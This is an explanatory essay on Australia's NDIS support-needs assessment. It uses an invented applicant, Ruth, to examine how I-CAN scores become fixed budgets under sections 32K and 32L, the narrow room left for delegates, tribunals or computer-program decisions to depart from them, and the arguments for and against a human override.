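# Human judgement and override in algorithmic assessments of disability support needs

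## How a support-needs tool turns an interview into a budget

A support-needs tool is a standard questionnaire or interview, with scoring rules, that records how much help a person needs in daily life. Disability and aged care agencies in several countries use such tools to allocate public money for support. An assessor interviews the applicant and completes the tool, and a set of rules then turns the answers into a funding level or a sum of money. Agencies vary widely in how far they let staff depart from that result.

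Ruth, an invented applicant, is 52, has multiple sclerosis and lives with her husband in Victoria, Australia. An assessor spends two hours with her and fills in the tool, whose rules produce a budget that pays for about ten hours of help a week. The assessor has heard about the weeks when Ruth cannot get out of bed alone and thinks ten hours are too few, but she is not allowed to change the figure. It is unclear whether the official who signs the plan can change it. Does this process leave room for meaningful human judgement, and at which step should someone be able to depart from the result?

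Ruth has already qualified for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disability, so only the amount of her funding has yet to be decided. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, will begin moving adults to a new planning process in April 2027 and expects to finish by December 2030, according to *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The paper describes how the department intends each step from interview to budget to work. The department is taking comments until 14 October 2026, has not yet published draft wording of the rules, and is waiting for the NDIA to finish testing the calculations.

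In the present process, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes in *Step 2. The support needs assessment*, an official asks the participant a series of questions at a planning meeting, and the participant brings reports from health professionals. *NDIS Rules* (2026), the department's summary of public comments, repeats the verdict of a government-commissioned review in 2023 that planning is "inconsistent and inequitable". Reports are also expensive, and in the NDIA's *New tool to deliver simpler pathway to disability supports* (2025) the responsible minister, Jenny McAllister, gave the time and money people spend on evidence as a reason for the change. In *I Cannot With This I-CAN Plan*, commongrounddisability, a blogger critical of the reform, quotes a former NDIA chief executive who told a Senate hearing that her staff could not read the 280-page reports they received.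 The blogger also concedes that families without money or contacts do badly under the present system, and that therapists may profit from what they recommend. The department also wants to control spending, though it puts this more softly, saying that it wants the scheme to be "sustainable".

### The interview and the scores

Ruth's interview will rest on a modified version of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, or I-CAN, version 6. Its developer, a small not-for-profit organisation in Sydney, launched the first version in 2002 and the sixth in 2022. According to the Centre for Disability Studies' *About the I-CAN*, the tool follows the World Health Organization's framework for describing how people function. It has 12 domains:

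- mobility
- domestic life
- self-care
- community, social and civic life
- communication
- learning and applying knowledge
- general tasks and demands
- lifelong learning
- interpersonal interactions and relationships
- behaviours of concern
- mental and emotional health
- physical health

Physical health has ten sub-domains and every other domain has four, which makes 54 in all. Self-care, for instance, covers eating and drinking, personal care, toileting and dressing.

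The interview is semi-structured. The assessor has topics to cover but can adapt the conversation to the person, and enters information only where it is relevant. A person who has no needs in some area can tell the assessor so and skip that section, according to the Centre for Disability Studies' *Information about the I-CAN Assessment* (2023). This saves time but risks missing needs. If Ruth says that she manages in the mornings, the assessor can move on or ask what managing looks like during a relapse. At the NDIA's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* (2025), disabled people and their representatives said that participants may need prompting to answer accurately, and members doubted that the rating scale could capture needs that come and go.

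For each relevant sub-domain, the assessor writes a short statement of what the person can do and with what support. She then rates the support twice, on scales from 0 to 5.

| Rating | How often the person needs support | How much support the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Continuously | Pervasive |
| 4 | Frequently | Extensive |
| 3 | Daily | Moderate |
| 2 | Weekly | Minor |
| 1 | Occasionally | Managed |
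| 0 | Never | Independent |

The two ratings add up to a "combined support intensity" between 0 and 10. A chart shows the average and highest intensity in each domain. The Centre for Disability Studies' *Instrument for the Classification & Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN) Report* (2025) is a sample report for a fictional client called John. His four mobility items score 4 for transfers (daily, managed), 4 for carrying things (weekly, minor), 0 for walking and 7 for transport (daily, extensive), so his average for mobility is 3.75 and his highest intensity is 7.

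Different needs can add up to the same score. John gets a 5 for eating because he needs a minor amount of help every day, a 5 for cleaning because he needs moderate help every week, and a 5 for household maintenance because other people do it all for him, but only occasionally. The separate ratings and written statements record these differences, but a funding rule that used only the sum would lose them.

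All the choices up to this point are input judgement, meaning discretion over what to ask, what to believe and how to score an answer before any calculation. The scales leave more room for this discretion than they appear to. Ruth dresses herself most weeks, but her husband dresses her during a relapse. An assessor could defend scoring this as "occasionally, extensive", "weekly, moderate" or, with the relapses in mind, "daily, moderate". The assessor also decides which category a need counts under. In the sample report, John's dry skin scores 0 under physical health because the assessor has already counted his skin care under personal care.

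Since so much depends on the assessor, her training matters. I-CAN's developer, the Centre for Disability Studies, admits allied health clinicians (occupational therapists, psychologists, social workers and others), nurses, behaviour support practitioners and clinicians with an education degree to its I-CAN course, and considers other applicants case by case. Candidates take a self-paced online course and submit one real assessment for feedback. To renew their accreditation each year, they watch a 20-minute webinar and pass a quiz. This accreditation doesn't qualify them to assess Ruth, because the NDIS uses a separate, customised version of the tool. The Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that only the NDIA will administer that version, using assessors it selects and trains itself. The agency told the December working group that its first 80 assessors would be allied health professionals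 or hold a relevant qualification.

### From scores to money

An I-CAN score measures need and doesn't include a dollar amount. John's sample report ends with a "Summary and Recommendations", in which the assessor argues for more one-to-one support and better staffing in his shared house. John's funder would still have to decide whether to agree. The NDIA's *Your support needs assessment report*, a draft of the document that NDIS participants will receive, reuses much of John's story but lists no section for recommendations. Instead, it lists "Your assessed supports", the types of support that result from applying the rules to the answers.

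Those rules also use information from two other sources. A questionnaire on personal and environmental circumstances records where Ruth lives, whether she works or studies, which equipment she has and how much unpaid help she gets. Some participants also need one or more of 23 targeted assessments, which cover matters such as epilepsy, continence, wheelchairs and home modifications. Each assessment has a table of the minimum evidence, a questionnaire with set response options and a manual.

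Suppose Ruth's occupational therapist recommends a powered wheelchair. The assessor checks the therapist's report against the evidence table and uses the report to answer the set questions. The health-related modules of the draft report have a comments box where the assessor is to explain which requirements Ruth's information did not meet, or which parts of the therapist's recommendation lacked the required evidence. The instructions for the box do not authorise the assessor to accept the recommendation despite those gaps.

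In the next step, classification, the rules assign Ruth to a funding level based on the recorded answers. The NDIS plan uses a series of levels for particular supports rather than a single grade for the whole person. The fictional participant in the NDIA's draft receives nursing support at level 8 for his breathing and level 2 for his epilepsy. *New framework planning*, an August 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes the rules that translate answers into needs as "instructions to assessors", which all assessors must use. An assessor who works through such instructions by hand still has to interpret them, but if software does the translation, she exercises no judgement after the answers are recorded. Members of the December working group wanted to know who would combine the parts of the assessment for scoring, and the August documents do not specify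 how staff and software will divide the work.

The budget method then converts the assessed supports into dollars. The department sorts supports into 18 categories. Eight form a flexible budget that the participant can spend fairly freely, while money in the other ten must be spent on a stated purpose. The calculation varies by type of support. The agency will rely on quotes for complex home modifications and on set funding levels for behaviour support. For help at home, it will estimate the hours needed and multiply them by a price. It will then adjust most amounts for remoteness, and reduce funding for help at home according to how often family and friends provide support and how durable that support is.

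The conversion from ratings to hours is not yet public, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the rules allow three and a half hours a week for daily help with dressing and half an hour for weekly help, at 70 dollars an hour. The assessor's choice between "daily" and "weekly" then changes Ruth's budget by 10,920 dollars a year. The rules also subtract more if the assessor records Ruth's husband as a frequent and durable source of help, and may subtract less if she notes that he is exhausted and may return to full-time work. Many who commented on the reform in early 2026 asked the department to treat such help as voluntary and finite.

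The department's proposal leaves little room for human judgement at the budget step. For community supports, it plans a default amount "rather than an amount determined through delegate discretion". A delegate is the official who holds the legal power to approve the plan. Of the 18 categories, only plan management, the service that handles a participant's invoices, has "delegate decision" as its route. Most of the discretion belongs to the officials who choose the levels, prices and deductions before they have met Ruth.

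### Approval, notice and review

The delegate in Ruth's case first checks that the assessment report is complete and complies with the rules, and later reviews the calculated budget as part of approving the plan. The NDIA emphasises this approval in *a new way of planning*, promising that "real people" will always approve plans. The same page explains that the agency must set the budget by applying the report under a method in the rules, so a person can approve a figure without having the power to replace it.

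The department's fact sheet also uses an invented participant, Thanh, who needs a new wheelchair. Her delegate considers the assessment, Thanh's needs and her experience of managing money, and approves a five-year plan that Thanh will manage herself. The choices shown are the length of the plan and who manages the funds. Similarly, in the NDIA's draft letter to participants, the agency decides plan length, funding periods and management at approval, while the method determines the budget.

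If the NDIA keeps to its draft letter, Ruth will receive her report before the agency prepares her plan, so she can point out an error before it affects her budget. According to the letter, she needs to act only if she thinks the report contains errors. She could fairly object that she cannot tell which errors matter until she knows how each rating affects her budget. People who commented on the reform asked for this information, and some also wanted the raw scores and weightings.

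If Ruth has concerns about the report, the delegate will discuss them with her and consider a replacement assessment, which means a new interview. Once the plan is in force, she can ask the agency to review its own decision internally, and after that she can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an external body. The commongrounddisability blogger is less hopeful about reviews than the official pages are, and predicts that a review will only trigger another assessment and another run of the same method. Whether the blogger is right depends on the statute. Ruth can also request a full reassessment before the scheduled date if her needs change significantly and permanently. According to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), which covers amendments that Parliament passed in August, the agency has 90 days to decide whether to carry one out.

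### Six things that people call human oversight

In its comments on the reform, the autism organisation Amaze (2026) asked for "meaningful human oversight" at every stage of planning. The request is understandable but hard to check, because the phrase could describe at least six arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a person does | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Input judgement | Chooses what to ask, what to believe and how to score it, before any result exists | The assessor asks about relapses and rates dressing as "daily" |
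| Override | Replaces the tool's result with a different one and records the reasons | The delegate raises ten hours to sixteen and explains why |
| Escalation | Sends a doubtful case to another official or panel, because the assessor may not change the result | The assessor refers the ten-hour result to a senior panel |
| Exceptions route | Applies a separate process, with its own legal test, to people whom the standard rules do not fit | An official finds that Ruth's relapses meet the test and sets her budget outside the formula |
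| Internal review | Reconsiders the decision within the agency after the person asks | Ruth objects and the agency looks at her plan again |
| Manual processing | Makes the decision from the start, without an automated result | A planner reads Ruth's reports and sets a budget, much as happens now |

These arrangements put the burden on different people. Internal review helps Ruth only if she notices the problem and has the energy to complain. An override lets staff who notice the problem act without waiting for her to complain. How much an exceptions route helps depends on how narrow the legal test is. Escalation helps little if the panel has no more power to change the figure than the assessor had.

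A replacement assessment differs from an override because it changes the answers and runs the tool again. It can correct a bad interview, but it doesn't help a person whose answers were accurate and whom the rules fit badly. Carevo's *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, a commercial guide and no substitute for the rules, says NDIA staff can only accept the generated plan or request a new assessment with different inputs. An assessor in that position who still wants sixteen hours for Ruth would be tempted to record whatever ratings produce them. Ruth would get her help, but the agency's record of her needs would be false.

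### Fixed rules and learned algorithms

At the December meeting, the NDIA and the University of Melbourne, its partner in developing the assessment, told the working group that the I-CAN "is not a computer algorithm". Many people who commented on the reform still worried that algorithms would displace human decisions. The I-CAN does rely on human judgement, because an assessor conducts the interview and chooses the ratings. But an algorithm, in the ordinary sense, is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into a result, so a budget method that the agency must follow step by step is an algorithm whether a computer or a clerk carries it out.

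Most tools that care agencies use to set support are simple by the standards of current software. Many are rules that people wrote down in advance. In the Care and Needs Scale, an Australian tool for people with brain injury, the assessor ticks yes or no against a list of needs in several groups, and Tate (2017), in *Care and Needs Scale (CANS)*, requires the final level to be in line with the highest group that contains a yes. One tick for tracheostomy care therefore puts a person in the top group, whatever the other answers. Other agencies use a regression. Statisticians take past data, for instance the hours of care that a sample of people received, and estimate how many hours go with each answer. The result is a formula of the form

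hours = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a recorded answer and each b is its estimated weight. The agency then applies the same weights to everyone until it revises them. In machine learning, by contrast, software may fit thousands or millions of such values, often in forms that nobody can read off as a rule, and developers may retrain the system as new data arrive.

The simpler methods are easier to inspect and always give the same result for the same answers, but they can still go wrong for an individual. A regression estimates the average for people who gave the same answers, some of whom need more. A written rule reflects the cases its drafters had in mind, and nobody can enter a fact that the questionnaire has no place for. Ruth could check every rating and multiplication, find no mistake, and still have no help in the weeks when she cannot get out of bed.

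## What NDIS law fixes and what it leaves to people

The kind of plan Ruth has determines whether anyone at the NDIA could give her more than ten hours. She currently has an "old framework" plan, under which a delegate decides which supports are reasonable and necessary for her, weighing value for money, the likely benefit of each support and the help her family provides. Parliament added to these considerations in August 2026. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), delegates must also consider the sustainability of the scheme, equity between participants with similar needs, and the risk of harm to family relationships if the NDIA refuses a support. The delegate therefore has to weigh the free help Ruth's husband can provide against the harm that providing too much could do to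 him.

Under the "new framework" plan that Ruth will eventually receive, a method written in advance sets the amount.

### Sections 32K and 32L

Parliament created the new framework in 2024 through an amending law, the Getting the NDIS Back on Track Act. In the version of the NDIS Act dated 3 October 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), section 32L covers the assessment of a participant's need for supports, and section 32K covers the calculation of total funding amounts. Ruth's interview falls under section 32L and her ten hours under section 32K.

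Most of the detail is in NDIS rules, which the responsible minister makes and which bind the agency as the Act does. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing matches each rule to its section of the Act: 32L(2) for the assessment process and tools, 32L(6) for the contents of the report, 32L(7A) for replacement assessments and 32K for the budget method. Its *Table of new framework planning rules* (2026) classes the budget method as a "Category A/Transitional rule". A category A rule needs the agreement of the Commonwealth and every state and territory. A transitional rule lapses after 12 months, according to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Ruth's first new budget could therefore be set under a temporary rule.

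The choice of tool is also set by the rules. In January 2026 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing named I-CAN version 6 in its fact sheet on the assessment. In the February edition it wrote only "core needs assessment tool", and by August it was describing a modified I-CAN. A future minister who preferred another tool could change a rule without amending the Act.

When the 2024 bill appeared, its critics could not tell who would carry out the assessments. PIAC's *Explainer NDIS Bill April 2024* (2024), from a legal centre in Sydney, noted that the government-commissioned review of 2023 had suggested an allied health practitioner or social worker with disability expertise. PIAC wanted the assessors to be health professionals who understood the participant's history. In its August 2026 consultation paper, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing defines the assessor as a "trained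 and accredited NDIA employee". That definition does not specify a profession or require the assessor to have met the participant before.

According to the same paper, the report must record the results of the interview, the questionnaire and any targeted assessments, and the types of support that follow from them. To calculate the budget, the NDIA considers the length of the plan, the supports in the report and the steps in the method. A letter from Ruth's neurologist is not on that list, so it can raise her budget only by changing an answer in the assessment. It has to arrive before the calculation and be relevant to a question the assessor is allowed to ask.

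A government document released under freedom of information law and published by the website Right to Know describes proposed amendments to section 32K. These would require the minister, when making the method, to consider that factors other than a person's impairments, including their environment, may affect their need for support. The minister would do this once for everybody, before any delegate opened Ruth's file.

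### Where a delegate may still choose

The department's August plans leave several choices to staff, most of them before or around the calculation.

| Step | Who acts | What that person can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Assessor | What to ask and how to rate it, within the tool and its manual |
| Targeted assessment | Assessor | Whether outside reports meet the minimum evidence in the rules |
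| Check of the report | Delegate | Whether it is complete, and whether to arrange a replacement assessment |
| Calculation | NDIA, using the method | No general power to substitute another amount |
| Approval | Delegate | Plan length, funding periods and who manages the money |
| Later variation | NDIA staff | Whether the reason for a change qualifies; the method sets the amount |

The replacement assessment could matter most to someone in Ruth's position, but the department is still asking the public when a delegate should arrange one. If the final rule requires a mistake in the report, Ruth will not qualify, because her answers were accurate. A wider rule might allow a new assessment whenever the budget plainly could not meet the person's needs. The delegate could then act on her doubts, though the same method would set the new budget.

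A variation changes part of a plan without a new assessment. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says it will suit short-term changes, such as urgent funding in a crisis or for the participant's safety. This might help Ruth during a relapse, but she would have to ask for it while she was ill, and NDIA staff would use the amount the budget method produced.

In August 2026, Parliament added one discretion over funding amounts to the new framework. If a participant receives compensation after the NDIA has developed her budget, the agency's chief executive may use their judgement to reduce her funding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing calls this a "very narrow" power. Legislation can therefore combine a fixed method with discretion over the amount, although this power only allows reductions.

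The same Act creates an exceptions route for people who need 24-hour care. If the minister cuts funding for a whole type of support and the cut applies to them, they can apply for a variation within 90 days, and the NDIA may increase their funding to maintain the care. Ruth cannot use this route because she does not need 24-hour care. It also covers only ministerial cuts, so it does not help people whose funding is too low because of the method itself.

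### When following a rule is unlawful

Australian law has long required officials to use the discretion a statute gives them. An official "fetters" her discretion if she applies a policy so rigidly that she never considers the person's own case. She acts under dictation if she lets somebody else, such as a manager, make a decision that the law gives her. A court can set aside a federal decision on either ground under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977.

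*Green v Daniels*, a 1977 High Court case, shows how this works in a benefits system. Karen Green, a 16-year-old school leaver in Tasmania, applied for unemployment benefit. Officials refused her under a departmental instruction that treated school leavers as ineligible until the summer holidays were over. Justice Stephen held that the instruction could not replace the tests in the statute, so the department had to consider whether Green herself met them. The department could still have guidelines and follow them in ordinary cases.

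This protection applies only where an official has discretion. If Parliament decides that a rule should settle the matter, an official who applies the rule without looking at individual merits is doing what the law requires. For Ruth's old plan, an internal instruction never to depart from a computer's figure would almost certainly be an unlawful fetter on that discretion. Under section 32K, refusing to depart from the figure would be lawful if the rules were valid and staff had applied them correctly. Her lawyer would have to challenge the rules or find an error in how staff applied them, because an argument that the delegate should have been more flexible would fail.

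The law can therefore require officials to use a tool and still leave room for their judgement, provided that the statute makes the tool's result something for the official to consider. If the statute instead sets the amount at the tool's result, the agency cannot let officials choose a different one. A delegate who disagreed with Ruth's ten hours and entered sixteen would be acting without legal power, however sensible her reasons.

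Fettering and dictation still matter where delegates have a choice. Suppose the final rules let a delegate decide whether a replacement assessment is appropriate, and an NDIA manager tells staff to refuse everyone whose only complaint is the size of the budget. If a delegate obeyed without considering Ruth's reasons, the decision would be open to challenge. The challenge would be much harder if the minister put the same restriction into the rules.

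The difference between a manual and a rule may become less clear, because NDIS rules can adopt another document "as in force or existing from time to time". Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's official explanation of the August amendments, acknowledges that a later edit to an adopted document changes the scope of the law that adopts it. The amendments authorise this for NDIS rules generally and require the minister to publish adopted documents on the agency's website. The memorandum justifies the approach mainly by citing price lists, which need frequent updates. But if the assessment rules adopted a scoring manual this way, its writers could change what counts as "moderate" support, and assessors would have to follow the new wording even though Parliament would have no new chance to disallow it.

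### The abandoned assessments of 2021

An earlier attempt to standardise NDIS planning failed before it reached this legal stage. In August 2020 the then minister, Stuart Robert, announced "independent assessments". Health professionals working for contractors would assess applicants and participants with standard questionnaires, and the NDIA would rely less on reports from people's own clinicians. In consultation papers that year, the NDIA also proposed using the results to produce a draft budget, which a delegate could still adjust in limited circumstances.

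Disability organisations objected that a stranger could not understand a complicated life in a few hours. Bruce Bonyhady, the NDIA's first chair, called the plan "robo-planning". In July 2021 the scheme's advisory council recommended against going ahead in that form, and Robert's successor, Linda Reynolds, dropped the plan after meeting state and territory ministers.

Bonyhady later co-chaired the 2023 review, which recommended a new support needs assessment. The present design addresses some of the earlier complaints, since assessors will work for the NDIA, the interview is a guided conversation, and clinicians' reports feed into the targeted assessments. However, the 2026 plans are stricter at the budget step than the ones ministers abandoned in 2021, because they do not describe the calculated amount as a draft that a delegate may adjust. The 2021 defeat settled no legal question, because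 political opposition ended the plan and no court ruled that an agency may not use a standard tool.

### The December 2025 briefing and the NDIA's replies

The argument resumed on 3 December 2025, when *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reported on a recent internal briefing for NDIA staff. According to the briefing, a computer program would generate funding and support plans, and staff would have no discretion to amend them. In a follow-up report by Guardian Australia, which had seen the briefing, advocates revived the word "robo-planning" and warned that the change would put participants' lives at risk.

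The NDIA's replies sounded like a denial. On 17 December the agency promised that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" would always approve plans, in a release quoted in Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. The NDIA's *Update on the new way of planning for the NDIS* adds that approval will not come from "automated systems". At the December working group described in the previous section, the agency and its university partner insisted that the I-CAN is not a computer algorithm.

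Both accounts can be true, because an official can approve a plan without the power to amend it. The answer about algorithms is similarly limited, because it concerns only the interview and the ratings, while the briefing concerned the program that produces the plan afterwards.

Official documents published since then support the briefing's central claim, though in milder language. In its August paper, the department prefers default amounts to "delegate discretion" for community supports. In the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the government expects new framework planning to involve "at least computer assisted decision making", with software doing complex calculations for a human delegate. Neither document gives that delegate a general power to replace the result. The NDIA could settle this by stating whether a delegate may approve a higher budget if they think a correctly calculated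 one is too low.

Some criticism goes further than this evidence. The UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* compares the plan with an unlawful automated scheme that raised welfare debts against hundreds of thousands of Australians, and warns that "the computer will have the final say". Its main concern is that an assessment may miss a person's real needs and so produce a bad budget. If the rules make a replacement assessment easy enough to get, it could correct that kind of error, but it would do little for Ruth, whose answers were accurate.

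Katherine McAlister, whose adult son has juvenile Huntington's disease, has a different fear. She told Dubbo Photo News that an "AI bot" would make the decision, and she started a petition to Parliament for safeguards. The official plans describe written rules and calculations, not a learning system that decides a person's case. But her request that a person check every cut in funding would still be relevant without such a system. An official could check the cut to her son's plan and agree that it was dangerous, but be able to offer him only a new assessment.

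### What the tribunal can change

The question of amendment arises again when Ruth goes to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Under the old framework, the tribunal can hear new evidence and replace the agency's decision with its own, including by granting more funding. *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) reported that agency executives confirmed at a Senate hearing that, under the new system, the tribunal would no longer have authority to alter a person's plan or reinstate funding. Most participants would be unable to appeal their total funding to any external body.

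People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* describes the remaining remedy as a reassessment by the original decision-maker. This supports the prediction of the blogger in the previous section, at least for the tribunal, because a successful challenge there would send Ruth back for another assessment and another run of the method.

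The department tells participants that they will "continue to have review and appeal rights". That is also accurate, since Ruth can still bring a case, but it leaves out the limits on what she can win. These limits exist partly because the tribunal generally has the powers of the official whose decision it reviews. If the delegate has no discretion over the amount, neither does the tribunal. A court could still decide whether the NDIA had obeyed the Act and the rules, but not whether Ruth should have sixteen hours.

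The outline of the 2026 amendments in the Parliament of Australia memorandum lists no measure that would restore the tribunal's power over the amount. The August changes help with delay. If the NDIA has not decided a request for an early reassessment within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, so the participant can seek review without applying again. The change behind the request no longer has to be unexpected, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing presents as recognising that some disabilities fluctuate. But the change must still be ongoing, a requirement Ruth's relapses may not meet because they end.

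The amendments also affect the role of outside clinicians. Only the participant, or someone with authority to act for her, will be able to request a reassessment, so Ruth's occupational therapist cannot start one herself. A new offence of giving the NDIA false or misleading information for planning purposes carries up to 12 months in prison. Honest clinicians have no reason to fear it, but some may write more cautiously about needs that vary from week to week.

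### Computer-made decisions after August 2026

Parliament passed the amendments on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed them the next day, according to the NDIA (2026). One part of the amending Act lets computer programs take official action under the NDIS Act. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate inquiry in May that the provisions would allow the automation of "a broad range of administrative action".

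New section 59B initially allows the NDIA's chief executive to arrange in writing for a computer program to act under four provisions. One covers the contents of old framework plans, with the stated aim of sorting supports into groups, and the other three cover payments. The agency handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day and could not process them by hand. The drafters left out sections 32K and 32L because they wanted to do more work on the planning process and talk to the states first. The minister can add those sections later through an instrument that Parliament may disallow.

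If a listed decision involves judgement, the chief executive must first write a "standard operating procedure instrument", which works as a decision tree. The instrument fixes the outcome for each set of circumstances, and a program must be able to establish those circumstances objectively. Any other case goes to a person. In the memorandum's example, the program can approve a claim for cheap equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the participant's plan. The chief executive must publish the proposed instrument at least seven days before making it.

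The Act also contains something close to an override. If the chief executive is satisfied that a program's action is not "correct or preferable", they may substitute a different action and backdate it to the day of the original. The agency must set out the kinds of substitution in its annual report. Where the law already requires notice of the decision, the notice must disclose that a computer made it, though failing to do so does not invalidate the decision.

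These protections apply to action that a program takes under section 59B, and Ruth may get little from them. According to the memorandum, the NDIA needs no special authority to use a computer that only performs calculations or recommends an outcome to a person. Software could therefore calculate Ruth's budget, and a delegate could approve it, without the minister adding section 32K to the list. In that case, neither the substitution power nor the duty to disclose the computer's role would apply. Even if the minister did add section 32K, the Act would still have to allow the substituted budget. The chief executive could correct a program that had applied the method incorrectly, but could not use the power to ignore the method.

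#### Is a computer's output a decision?

The Full Federal Court considered what counts as a decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and interest, and in 2014 the tax office sent him a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum of about $839,000 as full payment of both. An officer had entered details into a computer system that produced the letter from a template, but had not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid the lump sum, and the tax office later told him he still owed interest.

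Two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision ordinarily requires a person to reach a conclusion through some mental process and then express it, and the officer had not reached the conclusion stated in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

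The person who lost the case was the one who had trusted the letter, although the case is sometimes read as a protection against automated decisions. If a computer sent Ruth a letter promising sixteen hours, an agency could use the same reasoning to disown it. Section 59B removes this uncertainty for the provisions on its list by treating the program's action, for all purposes, as the chief executive's own. The agency therefore has to stand by the result, and the person affected can use whatever review rights normally apply.

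For sections 32K and 32L, which remain off the list, *Pintarich* gives the NDIA a reason to keep a person involved. A delegate who reads Ruth's plan, concludes that it follows the rules and approves it has made a decision. It is less certain that a delegate who clicks "approve" on hundreds of unread plans has made decisions. *Pintarich* does not require the delegate to be able to choose another amount, because a person can go through a real mental process and conclude that the law permits only one answer.

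### The rollout and a separate test for eligibility

The government first aimed to introduce the new plans from mid-2026, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning discussion paper*. After a consultation that drew 1,518 responses, the government moved the start to 1 April 2027, and the department cited the need to listen, test the process and share more detail. Adults will move over gradually, and children under 18 are not part of the first changes. Participants keep their current plans until the NDIA approves a new one, so some people will still benefit from delegates' older, wider discretion over funding for years after others have lost it.

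From 1 January 2028, a different assessment will determine who can enter the scheme. It measures functional capacity, meaning what a person can do in specified activities, whereas the I-CAN interview measures the support that people already in the scheme need. Applicants may use ordinary aids such as glasses, hearing aids or walking sticks during the new assessment. A technical advisory group will advise the government on thresholds, and new rules will then set the methods or criteria. A fixed threshold would be harsher than a fixed budget formula, because an applicant who falls just below it would get no NDIS plan. The government has yet to write the rules that will determine whether an official may admit someone whom the threshold fits badly.

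The August Act also requires an independent review of its effects, to run alongside a review of the 2024 law that must begin in October 2027. By then, the first adults will have had about six months on the new plans. The reviewers must consider participants' outcomes and their review and appeal rights.

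## The arguments for a fixed result and for a power to depart from it

Parliament made the new NDIS budget method binding, but it could have let delegates depart from the result. People who favour a binding result tend to think about how officials would use that power across hundreds of thousands of plans, while those who favour an override tend to think about the person whom the rules fit badly.

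### Why fix the result?

Suppose Colin has the same illness as Ruth, gives the same answers and also gets ten hours. If Ruth's delegate is generous and Colin's is strict, an override would leave her with sixteen hours and him with ten, though their needs don't explain the gap. A binding method prevents delegates from introducing such differences at the last step. That matters because the 2023 review called the scheme's present planning inequitable.

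The gaps may also follow a pattern. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied the teachers, police officers, welfare staff and other frontline workers who decide what people actually get from government. He argued that most of them want to respond to individuals but have too many cases to do so. At best they find decent ways of processing people in bulk, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. A power to override also favours people who know how to ask for it. Families with money and contacts do better under the present system, and would probably be better at persuading a delegate too.

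Letting delegates depart from the result could also raise spending. Suppose 1,000 people would each get ten hours of support a week, at an invented price of 70 dollars an hour. If delegates gave 5% of them six extra hours a week, the yearly bill would rise by about 1.1 million dollars, or 3%. An agency could budget for that if the rate stayed at 5%. But people are more likely to complain about getting too little support than too much, so most of the pressure on delegates is to add hours.

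Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, has defended a similar reform by saying that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion. The public policy researcher Laura Davy accepts in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that this may well be true. The figure alone does not show how much of the error came from assessors' judgement and how much from poor rules.

One argument for a fixed result is that people who may depart from a good rule usually make the results worse. Meta-analyses comparing expert judgement with simple formulas mostly favour the formulas. Assessors may give weight to a fact one day and ignore it the next, or feel more sympathy for likeable applicants. They also seldom find out whether their exceptions were right, because they cannot see what would have happened without them.

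### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who did much to establish the case for formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to override one. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, even if it has an excellent record, because its designers had no reason to include broken legs. Meehl thought such cases were rare, because the fact has to be clear and its effect close to certain, and he worried that clinicians would see exceptions far too often.

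Ruth's relapses are a weak example, since relapses are common in multiple sclerosis and a better questionnaire could ask about them. Suppose instead that an assault years ago left her unable to let a stranger wash her, so every new support worker needs several weeks of paid visits alongside her husband. Few designers would think to ask about that. They could add a question once they heard of it, but the next unusual case would involve something else.

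This complicates the argument from consistency. Ruth and Colin's recorded answers are alike, but their needs may not be. If their needs differ, giving both of them ten hours treats different cases the same way. As Davy writes, "consistency is not fairness". Lipsky thought the public wants both impartiality and compassion from its agencies, and described reformers limiting frontline discretion in one period and expanding it in the next.

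Some legal duties also favour individual treatment. One is the rule against fettering, though it protects Ruth only while a delegate has discretion. Australia has also ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which obliges governments to ensure "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments that a person needs in a particular case. That obligation supports having some way to deal with unusual needs, but it doesn't show that the assessor should do it. A well-designed exceptions process might work just as well.

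Supporters of an override also want someone who can answer for the result. If Ruth asks why she got ten hours, her assessor can point to the method, the delegate can point to the Act, and the people who chose the weights do not know her. Davy argues that officials can use an algorithm to distance themselves from decisions with moral consequences. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes American caseworkers who must use tools that reduce their discretion but still take the blame when families suffer.

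Giving staff an override could strengthen or weaken accountability. Evans and Harris (2004), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, warn that politicians can use professional discretion to avoid blame. If ministers set the budget too low and let assessors make exceptions, they can blame the assessors when people in hard cases go without help. It is fair to hold an assessor responsible for how she uses an override, but not for a shortage of money.

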